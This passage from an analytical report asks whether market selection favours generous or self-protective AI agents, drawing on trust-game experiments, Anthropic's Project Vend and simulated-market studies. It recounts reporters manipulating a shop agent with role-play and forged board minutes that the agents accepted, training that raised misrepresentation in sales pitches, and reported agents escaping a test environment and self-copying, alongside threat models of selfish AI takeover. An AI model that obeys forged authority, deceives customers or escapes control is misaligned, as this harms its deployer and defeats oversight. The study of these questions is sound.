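*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine online experiments with 1,975 people in the United States. Each person played one game once and knew whether the other player was a person or an AI agent. The AI agent cooperated as often as people had in the same role. Participants received $0.50 and could earn up to $2 more.

In their Trust game, the first player can stop, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player, who can then share, for 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. When a person had trusted them, 75 per cent of second players shared, compared with 34 per cent when an AI agent had. At those rates, a person who trusts earns 0.75 × 70 = 52.5 points on average, while an AI agent that trusts people earns 0.34 × 70 = 23.8, less than the 30 it would get by stopping.

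| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, final choice | 43% | 22% |

Chicken resembles the Hawk-Dove game described earlier, in which mutual defection is the worst result for both players. In the Stag Hunt, a player who defects on a cooperator earns more than the cooperator but less than it would have earned by cooperating. In the Reciprocity game, one player takes a risk from which it could gain nothing, and the other then chooses between splitting the money and taking all of it.

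People who took everything from a kind AI agent in the Reciprocity game reported much less guilt than people who did the same to a person. Karpus and his co-authors suggest that people may not regard a machine's cooperation as a sacrifice that calls for one in return. Distrust does not explain why people cooperated less with AI agents, because 83 per cent of second players in the Trust game had predicted that the AI agent would cooperate, and 79 per cent had predicted it of a person. A wish to beat the machine doesn't explain it either, because people would then also have defected more against AI agents in the Stag Hunt, where the small difference was not statistically significant.

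The Trust result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The differences in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken are less certain, because they are significant at the usual 5 per cent level only in a one-sided test and would narrowly miss it in a two-sided test.

Exploiting a partner in the Trust game also gained a player only 60 cents, with no effort or risk. A false refund claim takes some of both, so the experiments may overstate how often real customers would exploit an agent, though larger gains might tempt more people. In most of the experiments, nobody received the AI agent's points. When the researchers told some participants that the money would go to the institution behind the agent, people still exploited it in the Trust game. That version is closest to a deployed agent, whose losses fall on a company.

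*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with those of 604 Americans who had played earlier. In Japan, 56 per cent of second players shared with an AI agent that had trusted them, and 66 per cent shared with a person. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation was practically the same with both, at 42 and 41 per cent. Japanese participants who exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans.

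The 2025 article describes the exploitation of machines as absent in Japan, but the data support only the claim that there is less of it. According to a calculation in the article, the study had a 23 per cent chance of detecting a gap of the size observed. Even so, the difference between the countries is large enough to change which agent does better. At the Japanese rate, an agent that trusts people earns 39.2 points, which is more than it earns by stopping.

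One-shot play limits all these results more than the small stakes do. An agent that meets each person only once cannot later withdraw its cooperation, even if its generosity is conditional. Ophelia Deroy, senior author on the 2021 study, warned in LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that people will use a robot selfishly if they realise it is "cooperative no matter what". She was describing unconditional generosity, and the experiments provide evidence mainly about that kind.

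Repeated games give the agent a chance to respond. *When Trust Collides* (2025) had participants play 50 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma against each of three opponents, presented as a person, a rule-based AI agent and a language model. All three were in fact GPT-4-turbo agents that aimed to maximise their own scores. The design can show how a label changes people's behaviour towards a self-interested agent, but not whether people exploit a generous one.

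### Which kind of generosity language models show

We can test whether an agent's generosity is conditional by comparing how often it cooperates after its partner has cooperated with how often it cooperates after its partner has defected. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) made this comparison for 25 models, using a set of games that included a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the running game's payoffs.

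| Model (developer) | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI) | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B (Meta) | 14.3% | 22.2% |

The first three are conditional cooperators. Opus 4.6 almost always cooperates in the first round. If it then cooperated at these rates in every later round of the running game, a partner that always defected would earn about 16 points over ten rounds, and one that always cooperated would earn about 28. Against an unconditional cooperator, the same partners would earn 50 and 30. Opus 4.6 can still be exploited in the last round, where it cooperated 57 per cent of the time even though it could no longer punish defection. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the last round, so it takes advantage of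 any partner that still does.

Affonso tested the most advanced models only against fixed strategies and only once per combination, so the individual percentages are rough. Smaller open models may be less discriminating. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared five of them, including Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with people. When players changed partners, people cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time, while several of the models cooperated more than 80 per cent of the time. A player who won't meet the same partner again has little to gain from cooperating, so these models' cooperation is closer to unconditional generosity.

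Conditional generosity is unusually easy in a matrix game because the agent can see every defection in its prompt. An agent working for a shop has to detect for itself when a customer is lying.

### Shops that gave their stock away

The best-documented case of a deployed agent giving too much is Anthropic's *Project Vend*. For about a month in 2025, an agent called Claudius, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, helped set it up. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit.

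The model lost money. Employees talked it into offering many discount codes, and it let other customers use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that 99 per cent of its customers qualified for its 25 per cent staff discount, it announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic speculated that training the model as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests.

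Some of the losses had little to do with generosity. The shop's value fell most sharply because Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes and then priced them below cost, having quoted prices without research. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that it could have bought for $15. A purely self-protective agent with the same poor grasp of prices would have made these mistakes too.

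Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company moved to newer models, Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and changed how the shop worked. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. Its prompts made it check prices and delivery times before quoting. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive, and financial decisions needed its approval. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

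After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused over a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many as it refused. Much of the generosity had therefore shifted from discounts and free items to refunds and store credits. This may have cost the shop more, since a discount gives up part of the price and a refund all of it. Suppose a shop sells everything at $10 and goes from 100 discounts of 20 per cent and 10 refunds to 20 such discounts and 30 refunds. The total cost rises from $300 to $340. Anthropic wrote that the shop may have become profitable in spite of Cash, its chief executive.

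The visible costs, advance payment, and compulsory checks worked better. They removed openings that customers could exploit, and honest customers lost little beyond a longer wait and a more realistic price. However, the shop's results do not show the effect of any one change, because the models improved at the same time and employees grew tired of pressing for deals.

Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tried versions from both phases in late 2025 and were more persistent. Joanna Stern, whose account To Vima republished, writes that the first version kept to its rules while only a few colleagues could message it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One persuaded it, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it declared a free-for-all. Another cited a fake company rule and demanded that it stop charging, so it cut every price to zero. It also gave away a PlayStation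 5 it had bought for "marketing purposes", and ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, the agent could spend up to $80 per purchase. This limit did not prevent the PlayStation purchase, and a purchase limit does not restrict what an agent gives away. Capping the agent's generosity would have required a limit on what each journalist could receive.

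The second version, with Cash in charge, refused price cuts for a while. A reporter then produced a forged company document and fake board minutes that suspended Cash's authority and all for-profit sales. Both agents accepted them, and everything was free again. The reporter relied on deception more than on an appeal to generosity. A self-protective agent that believed the same minutes would also have stopped charging, so making the agent less generous to customers would still have left the deployer vulnerable. The deployer needed an agent that checked who had the authority to give it orders.

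These customers were testers who enjoyed breaking the shop, so their behavior is weak evidence of how often ordinary customers exploit an agent. A later shop with a more typical public, Andon Market in San Francisco, gives a hint. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that an agent called Luna handles stock, prices and hiring there while human staff greet customers. The headline problem in Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) was bad stock control, not giveaways.

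### From exploitation to selection

A generous agent that people exploit earns less than it would have earned from honest customers, but it may still earn more than a self-protective agent. Anyone who argues that competition will remove generosity therefore has to show more than that exploitation lowers earnings. They also have to say which agent would replace the generous one.

The argument works for unconditional generosity. Exploiters decide how much an unconditionally generous agent loses, and in the refund table the conditionally generous agent does at least as well with both customers. Unconditional generosity can survive where there are no exploiters, as unconditional cooperators could among conditional ones. It declines as soon as exploiters arrive, but the disposition that replaces it need not be self-protective.

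The Trust game illustrates this. Suppose an agent meets each person twice, and 34 per cent of people always share while the rest always take everything. Over the two meetings, the three possible agents earn:

- **Never trusts:** 30 + 30 = 60 points.
- **Always trusts:** 0.34 × 140 = 47.6 points.
- **Trusts until betrayed:** 0.34 × 140 + 0.66 × 30 = 67.4 points.

If each pair met only once, never trusting would earn more than conditional trust. A second meeting is enough to reverse this, even though two thirds of people exploit conditional trust at the first opportunity. The conditional agent would earn even more if some exploiters shared the first time so they could take everything the second time.

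Selection can therefore remove conditional generosity only under other conditions, such as when the agent rarely meets anyone twice, cannot recognise the people it does meet again, cannot detect exploitation, as Claudius could not, or has checks that cost more than they save. Wrongly accusing honest customers reduces the agent's advantage, but not necessarily by much. If the conditionally generous refund agent turned away a fifth of honest claims at no further cost, it would gain 8 per honest customer instead of 10, and would still beat the self-protective agent when up to 21 per cent of customers were exploiters, instead of 25 per cent.

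Capped generosity depends on different conditions, because the deployer sets the most that each customer can take. If the shop gains 10 from an honest customer and loses at most *B* to an exploiter, the policy is profitable as long as exploiters make up less than 10/(10 + *B*) of customers. That threshold is 14 per cent when *B* is 60 and 50 per cent when *B* is 10. A deployer that faces more exploiters can lower the cap instead of abandoning generosity. Lowering the cap stops working when it becomes too low to win any later business from honest customers, or when exploiters can easily pose as new customers.

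## Whether deployed AI agents fit the model's assumptions

The theory assumes that one payoff determines which dispositions spread, so applying it to AI agents requires identifying whose gains and losses make up that payoff. Suppose a shop's support agent gives too much away. The shop can rewrite the agent's instructions, switch to another developer's model, or keep the agent until the losses put the shop out of business. Any of these would remove a generous agent from the market, but they work through different payoffs.

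### Four levels of selection

| What varies | Payoff | How a successful variant spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of a model in training | Training reward | Training moves the model towards whatever scored well |
| Models on the market | The developer's sales | More deployers buy the model, and its developer builds on it |
| *System prompts*, the standing instructions that deployers give their agents | The profit that the deployer credits to the agent | The deployer keeps the prompt, and other deployers copy it |
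| Firms | The deployer's total profit | Profitable firms grow, and others close |

Training reward has the weakest connection to a shop's profit. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes two common methods, which train a model to give answers that human raters would probably score highly or that fit principles its developer has written. Neither score includes the price the agent charges for a pair of headphones. A rater who reads a transcript of the agent refunding a polite customer will probably approve, and training may then produce an agent more generous than any shop would have chosen. Anthropic suspected that training had a similar effect on Claudius, the agent that gave away its stock.

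A developer's sales depend partly on its customers' profits, but a shop also buys a model for its accuracy, speed and price, and the disposition comes with it. Suppose a new model saves a shop 3 per claim by making fewer errors and costs it 1 per claim by being too generous. The shop gains 2 per claim by buying it, so generosity spreads even though it loses money. If the shop can remove the generosity with a line in the system prompt, it gains the full 3. Selection among prompts can therefore remove a disposition that selection among models has spread, provided that the model follows its prompt.

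The theory's material payoff is the deployer's profit, so the theory applies most directly to prompts and firms. But firms close slowly and for many reasons. Deployers are most likely to keep or drop a disposition because of its own effect on profit when they compare prompts, or models that are otherwise alike.

### Variation, inheritance and spread

Deployed agents differ in disposition. The 25 models Affonso tested ranged from conditional cooperators to models that hardly ever cooperated, and deployers can add variation by changing a prompt.

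However, a developer's update can change a large part of the market overnight, which violates the theory's assumption that new dispositions arrive a few at a time. In the earlier coordination game, where agreeing on *a* pays 2 and agreeing on *b* pays 1, a market that always chooses *b* can resist entrants who choose *a* if they make up less than a third of the market. But if a developer that supplies 40 per cent of the agents switches them all to *a*, those agents earn 0.8 on average while the rest earn 0.6, and selection moves the rest of the market to *a* as well. In a market with a few large developers, an evolutionarily stable outcome may therefore be easy to overturn, whether it is good or bad.

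Inheritance is almost perfect while a model stays on sale, because every copy has the same parameters. It is much less reliable from one model to the next. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that developers borrow freely from each other and may replace whole designs instead of modifying them. Borrowing fits the evolutionary model, since replicator dynamics can describe firms that copy each other's prompts as well as parents that pass on genes. Replacement is a bigger problem, because if a developer retires a generous model and its successor is strict, generous agents disappear from every shop that used it, however much they were earning.

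For payoffs to drive the spread of dispositions, deployers must also be able to tell which agent earns more. In the refund example, suppose the shop's gain of 10 from an honest claim comes from paying a refund of 30 now and earning 40 in profit from sales over the following year. If a fifth of claims are false, the lenient agent earns 2 per claim. But when only a quarter of the later sales have come in, it appears to lose 22 per claim, and it doesn't break even until about 94 per cent of them have. A deployer that reviewed its agents every quarter would therefore drop the lenient agent, even though it is profitable over the full year.

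Chance makes the comparison even harder. Each claim brings either a gain of 10 or a loss of 30, so even a patient shop would need about 250 claims to distinguish an average gain of 2 from luck by the usual statistical standard.

### Stable preferences and the speed of learning

The theory models each agent as acting on a fixed preference. Hadfield and Koh cite several experiments in which language models chose as if they were maximising expected utility. But they also cite a 2025 study in which Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell questioned whether models have stable preferences that people can steer. The theory requires only that an agent have a steady tendency in one role, and a refund agent with fixed instructions may well have one.

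The model fits less well when a counterpart can change an agent's disposition. Counterparts in the earlier models respond to a disposition, whereas the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporters talked their vending agent into a different one. Selection on such an agent acts mainly on how easily people can persuade it, and much less on its initial generosity.

It can also be unclear what counts as one agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical request that sets off seventeen copies of one model, which then work with models from other companies. For selection by profit, the unit is whatever the deployer keeps or drops as a whole. In the second phase of Anthropic's shop, that unit was Claudius, its chief executive Seymour Cash, and the tools they used.

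Arbel and colleagues expect selection to make such groups more consistent. They propose a new kind of company, owned by people but run by AIs, and argue that such a company would waste its resources and fail if it gave control to agents with conflicting goals. If they are right, a firm could have a stable disposition even when the models inside it do not.

The model also assumes that behaviour settles before the shares of the types change. Two agents that can read each other's instructions may adjust within one exchange. But customers need weeks or months to learn how a shop treats them, while the shop can change its prompt in minutes. The lenient shop's gain of 2 per claim turned into a loss of 6 once dishonest customers had found it. A brief trial would show only the gain, even if the shop waited to count all the later sales from the claims in the trial.

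A deployer who compares agents too early can therefore undervalue leniency if the sales it brings come later, or overvalue it if exploiters arrive later.

### Competitors and possible entrants

Many deployers write prompts but few developers train models, so the assumption of many competitors holds better for prompts than for models. Hadfield and Koh suggest that the number of deployers could also shrink. A firm can use the data its agents produce to improve all their copies at once, which may lower large firms' costs and help them grow.

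Shared models also mean shared errors. If every shop's agent overestimates how many claims are false, comparing the shops' profits won't reveal the mistake.

The strongest theorems assume that agents with any possible disposition can enter. Hadfield and Koh note that firms can choose an AI agent's preferences much more flexibly than a human employee's, at least in principle. Firms can *fine-tune* commercial models by training them further on the firm's own data, and they can download and modify *open-weight* models.

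Changing one trait may change others, though. Hadfield and Koh mention an experiment in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also suggested that someone with marriage troubles hire an assassin. A deployer that trains its agent to be tougher on false claims may therefore also make it less honest.

Some entrants may be hard to obtain. If the leading developers train their models not to lie, a deployer that relies on those models will struggle to deploy a mimic, although a firm that modifies an open-weight model might succeed. When entrants are missing, more dispositions can last than the theorems allow. One of the entrants that undermined cooperation in the earlier sections cooperated at random exactly 60% of the time with counterparts that tolerated this. It could be a long time before anyone deployed such an agent.

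### Whether competition breeds selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, drew a much more alarming conclusion from the same kind of competition in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). His argument has three steps:

1. Natural selection occurs whenever individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Hendrycks takes these conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin and argues that competing AI systems meet them.
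2. Natural selection usually produces selfish behaviour. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as between relatives or where individuals return favours, and these are unlikely to apply to AIs that far surpass humans.
3. Companies and militaries will adopt the most effective agents to beat their rivals and will hand over more and more decisions to them.

He concludes that the most successful agents will probably deceive people, gain power and have little regard for human interests.

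*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's argument, uses "selfish" for traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. A refund agent that customers loved could be selfish in this sense if its popularity led shops to give it control over more of their business, while a strict agent that its shop could easily replace would not be. So even if Hendrycks is right, generous agents may survive, and if competition removes them, the remaining agents need not be selfish in this sense.

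The third step matters most for shops. Deployers have a reason to adopt the most effective agents, but whether those agents are generous depends on visibility, matching and exploitation, as the earlier sections showed.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development could meet Lewontin's conditions but argue that these are only a minimum. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In a typical Darwinian case, small undirected changes pass from parents to offspring. AI development is far from this, because engineers can partly predict what a change will do, make large changes at once, and decide which systems to release.

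Boudry and Friederich mainly object that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" between his first two steps. Lewontin's conditions also cover breeding, in which people decide which animals reproduce. But the evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from *blind* selection, where nobody decides. Breeders have produced meek and obedient dogs, even though dogs vary, inherit traits and differ greatly in how many offspring they leave. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated animals are not necessarily safe, since people have also bred dogs to fight.

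They argue that competition in a market need not change this. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. The comparison works less well for support agents, because a passenger can look up an airline's safety record before buying a ticket, while a customer usually finds out how a shop handles refund claims when she makes one. In the domestication analogy, the deployer is the breeder. That is a reason to expect agents that serve the shop, but it doesn't settle whether the shop does better with a generous agent or a strict one.

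### Breeders and ecosystems

The debate resumed in April 2026, when the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels wrote about "evolvable AI" in the journal *PNAS*. Their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, contrasts two scenarios. In a *breeder* scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an *ecosystem* scenario, selection arises from an open environment and humans have less control. Müller, Szathmáry and Steels argue that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

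*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, does not treat breeding AI systems as safe. It explains that farmers bred animals for traits that had no effect on whether people could control them, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people and escape control. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replied that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control.

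The part of the exchange most relevant to the market for agents is about who does the selecting. Müller and his co-authors objected that open-weight models are easy to copy and modify, so many different people decide which versions succeed. Even if a developer selects for docility, a platform may later select for engagement, and the market may reward whoever releases first. Boudry answered that selection by many people is still breeding. Dog breeders also had different aims, and they produced many kinds of dog rather than one selfish kind.

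Boudry is right that such selection is not blind, but deliberate choices by each firm can still lead to a result that no firm wanted. In Fershtman and Judd's model, both owners chose their managers' aims carefully, and both earned less than if neither had done so. Deployers of AI agents could likewise end up with a result none of them wanted if each had a good reason to replace its own generous agent.

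In a July 2026 letter to *PNAS*, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry conceded that developers may understand little of what they select, but noted that dog breeders knew nothing of genetics for thousands of years. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in *Reply to Boudry*, published in the journal the same month, that breeding can go wrong because people can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Shops face a smaller version of this problem. If customers can talk an agent into giving everything away in one conversation out of 5,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has an 82 per cent chance of missing this flaw.

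Müller and colleagues also cited reports that AI systems had copied themselves without explicit instructions, sometimes by exploiting security flaws. A reader of Boudry's essay raised a newer case in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. These cases show some loss of control over agents, but escaping is not enough to create an ecosystem.

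*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) lists five things to check: whether a system can create new instances, whether its prompts, memories or code carry over to those instances, whether what carries over can change, whether something selects among the versions, and whether the system has access to outside resources. A commercial support agent has several of these properties, but the deployer normally decides whether to run another copy.

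If agents ever took over the decision about which agents get copied, an agent could spread by paying strangers to run copies of it, even if this ruined its deployer. This report's results on generous agents would then no longer apply directly, because they assume that an agent's spread depends on its deployer's profit. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines that are quick to copy themselves take over the economy.

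### Firms that choose dispositions with foresight

A shop that rewrites its agent's prompt usually has a particular result in mind. In models of *strategic delegation*, each firm chooses its agent's goal, taking into account how other agents will respond, and then the agents play. Fershtman and Judd's 1987 model of owners and managers is the standard example. In 1999, Martin Dufwenberg and Werner Güth compared strategic delegation with indirect evolution in a market where two sellers offer the same product.

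The two approaches agree in many cases because the choice that earns an owner the most against a given rival is also the one that earns an entrant the most among residents of that rival's kind. In the earlier example of Fershtman and Judd's market, each manager put a weight of 20 per cent on sales revenue in equilibrium. An owner whose rival has chosen 20 per cent earns 2 if she chooses the same, and 1.78 if she chooses 0 or 40 per cent. Suppose instead that a large population of firms, all with a weight of 20 per cent, meets in random pairs and nobody looks ahead. Entrants with a weight of 0 or 40 per cent also earn 1.78 while residents earn 2, so selection removes the entrants.

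If rivals cannot see an agent's goals, the commitment effect disappears from both models. In a large market with random matching, both models then predict that agents will behave as payoff maximisers.

They differ when there are few firms and each copies whichever is ahead. Suppose Fershtman and Judd's market has only two firms, and each can see the other's weight. A firm gets furthest ahead of its rival by putting a weight of 50 per cent on revenue, whatever weight the rival has chosen. When both do this, the price falls to the cost of making each unit, and neither makes any profit. Owners who cared only about their own profit would have chosen 20 per cent and earned 2 each.

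Assortative matching can also make the two models give different results. In the shared catalogue example, when agents met their own kind half the time, selection supported agents that contributed 1.5 and earned 1.875. A single deployer that switched to a payoff maximiser would earn 2 at first, because it would meet only generous agents. Once other firms had copied it and the copies met each other half the time, they would average 1.75, and selection would work against them. A deployer that looked only one step ahead would still switch, because its only reason not to would be the expectation of being copied.

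Foresight also allows firms to settle into different roles. In the earlier contest over a scarce part, payoff maximisers yielded to hawks, the agents that always insist. If one firm can publicly commit to a hawk first, its rival does best to deploy an agent that yields. Selection in a single population instead led to a mixture with 77 per cent hawks. But if two firms with foresight must choose at the same time and neither can claim the stronger role, in equilibrium each also chooses a hawk with 77 per cent probability.

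Real deployers probably combine the two processes, using some foresight to decide what to try and results to decide what to keep. Anthropic had a clear idea of what had gone wrong in its shop when it added Seymour Cash, but refunds then tripled. Selection can correct such mistakes, as long as they show up in the accounts.

### Which agents developers sell

Hadfield and Koh think AI could make delegation more powerful because a firm can choose its agent's preferences so freely. They describe a "preference selection game" in which people first choose their agents' preferences, and then the agents bargain. Firms often want a negotiator that is less desperate for a deal than they are.

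Suppose two agents have to divide 10, and each agent's firm sets the minimum it will accept. If one agent has a visible minimum of 7, a payoff-maximising counterpart accepts 3 because the alternative is nothing. If both firms set a minimum of 7, there is no deal and both get nothing. Hadfield and Koh warn that this could become a race to the bottom that destroys the gains from bargaining.

Developers have their own reasons to favour particular dispositions. Hadfield and Koh point out that an agent's value to one buyer depends on which agents other buyers have. An agent that works best with agents of the same type becomes more valuable as more buyers adopt it, so a developer with many customers could profit from selling agents that cooperate with each other. Another developer might profit from an agent that exploits the popular one.

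Hadfield and Koh also raise the possibility of "backdoor collusion", in which a developer sells competing firms agents that keep prices high. In the headphone example where agents set prices, each shop earned 0.469 with the disposition that selection favoured. A developer that supplied both shops could raise each shop's profit to 0.5 by offering agents that weigh both shops' profits equally, and could take part of the gain in fees. Either shop could still earn more if it alone switched to a payoff maximiser, so the arrangement would last only if switching were difficult or neither shop realised what it could gain.

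## Experiments on selection among AI agents

A deployer that drops its losing agents and copies its profitable ones may change more about them than it intended. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) showed this with twenty agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. The study provides a concrete example for the debate over whether AI systems evolve.

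### Two markets and a control

In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for each *token* (a word or part of a word) they wrote.

An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt, and a new one replaced it. To write the new agent's prompt, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation". The agents had no memory, and nobody told them the payment rule or how they were doing. They therefore could not adjust their behaviour to earn more, and only the mix of prompts could adapt to the market.

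At first, the average agent lost a little over 200 units a round in both markets, with 37 per cent of answers correct and about 310 tokens used per answer. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Final agents descended from the leading founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 47% |
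| Charges per token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 93% |
| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 32% |

By the end, prompts in the first market included instructions to work step by step and double-check, while one prompt in the second market read "You are a silent calculator".

The last row is the *neutral control*, in which the researchers removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents, so profit had no influence. A steady change here would have to come from the rewriting, for example if Claude tends to add advice to be careful.

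Accuracy in the control rose by 29 points. The rise was not statistically significant after Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran (p = 0.117), but it was before the correction (p = 0.039), so it would be unwise to treat it as zero. The market with fines ended 27 points above the control, so a good part of its improvement might have happened without any selection. The market with token charges ended 57 points below the control, so it is clearer evidence of selection.

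### Traits that change together

Accuracy collapsed in the second market, even though no rule rewarded wrong answers, because accuracy and token use are *correlated traits*, meaning that they have a common cause and so change together under selection. Claude does long multiplication by writing out the steps, so an agent that writes less makes more mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. It was 0.78 in the neutral control, so selection did not create the link.

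Generosity, which the experiment did not measure, could rise or fall in the same way. Suppose shops compare their support agents only by how many tokens they use per refund claim. An agent that pays at once writes less than one that asks for proof and argues about it, so generous agents would spread, even if the refunds cost far more than the tokens saved. But if the agents that use the fewest tokens refuse claims in a single line, strict agents would spread instead.

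We can't tell which will happen without measuring how the two traits vary together in the model concerned. As a rough rule, the change in the second trait is the change in the first multiplied by the slope of the line relating them. If agents that write 100 fewer tokens grant 4 percentage points more of their claims, selection that cuts 150 tokens would raise the share of claims granted by about 6 points. With the opposite slope, the share would fall by about 6 points.

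Making the second trait affect agents' payoffs too can prevent this. If both of Pilgrim's rules had applied at once, agents like those that won under fines would have lost 373 units a round, and agents like those that won under token charges would have lost 510, so selection between the two would have favoured accuracy. Similarly, a shop that counts refunds and later sales when comparing its agents is less likely to change their generosity by accident.

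A disposition can also spread because it happens to be in a prompt that spreads for other reasons. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. If that founder's prompt had included a sentence about refunds, its descendants might have inherited the sentence, unless repeated rewriting removed it.

Training can have similar side effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write pairs of sales pitches for real products. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose one pitch from each pair, and the researchers trained each model on the majority's choices. They did the same with campaign messages for simulated voters and posts for simulated social media users. In one version of the training, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

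With that version, Llama's pitches beat those of the untrained model 55.9 per cent of the time. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent. El and Zou report this as a 14 per cent increase, but it amounts to about three more pitches in a test of 1,024. The largest effect was on Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, but in Llama's posts it fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent.

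When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by demographic facts such as age and income instead of short biographies, misrepresentation and populist language still increased on average. Disinformation in campaign messages did not increase, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The evidence therefore supports the claim that some kinds of dishonesty increase as a side effect, but not that models treat people worse in general.

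The simulated customers could not check claims about a product, so the model faced no penalty for a false claim that made its pitch more attractive. For the same reason, a model that generously told customers about a product's flaws could lose the comparison.

### Selection on cooperation

In all these experiments, cooperation was at most a side effect. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) made it the trait under selection, using models now several generations old. Twelve agents played a *donor game*, in which one agent gives away part of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, but donors could see what the recipient had given in the previous round and part of the chain of donations before that. After twelve rounds, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents then read the survivors'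 strategies and wrote their own versions. The process ran for ten generations.

Cooperation rose in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell in all five with GPT-4o. The first generation's generosity may have affected the Claude results. First-generation agents gave away an average of between 50 and 54 per cent of their resources in the three runs where cooperation rose, and 44 and 47 per cent in the other two.

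But the design could not separate selection from biased copying. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had just read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Generosity could therefore have changed even if the survivors had been chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged this possibility, and Pilgrim's group included a neutral control because of it. There was also some sign of selection. The survivors had given more than the agents that dropped out in six generations of the best Claude run, but in only two generations of the best GPT-4o run.

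In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs from this report's running example. The models turned the strategies into computer code, which played matches of 1,000 rounds. Selection followed a *Moran process*, in which agents that earn more are more likely to be copied exactly, and each copy replaces another agent. This continues until only one type is left.

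Each population had twelve agents, either four of each type or eight aggressive ones and two of each of the other types. In some conditions, a tenth of all choices flipped by accident. The table shows how often aggressive agents took over when the models wrote strategies from a direct description of the game.

| Model | Equal start | Equal start, with errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, with errors |
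|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
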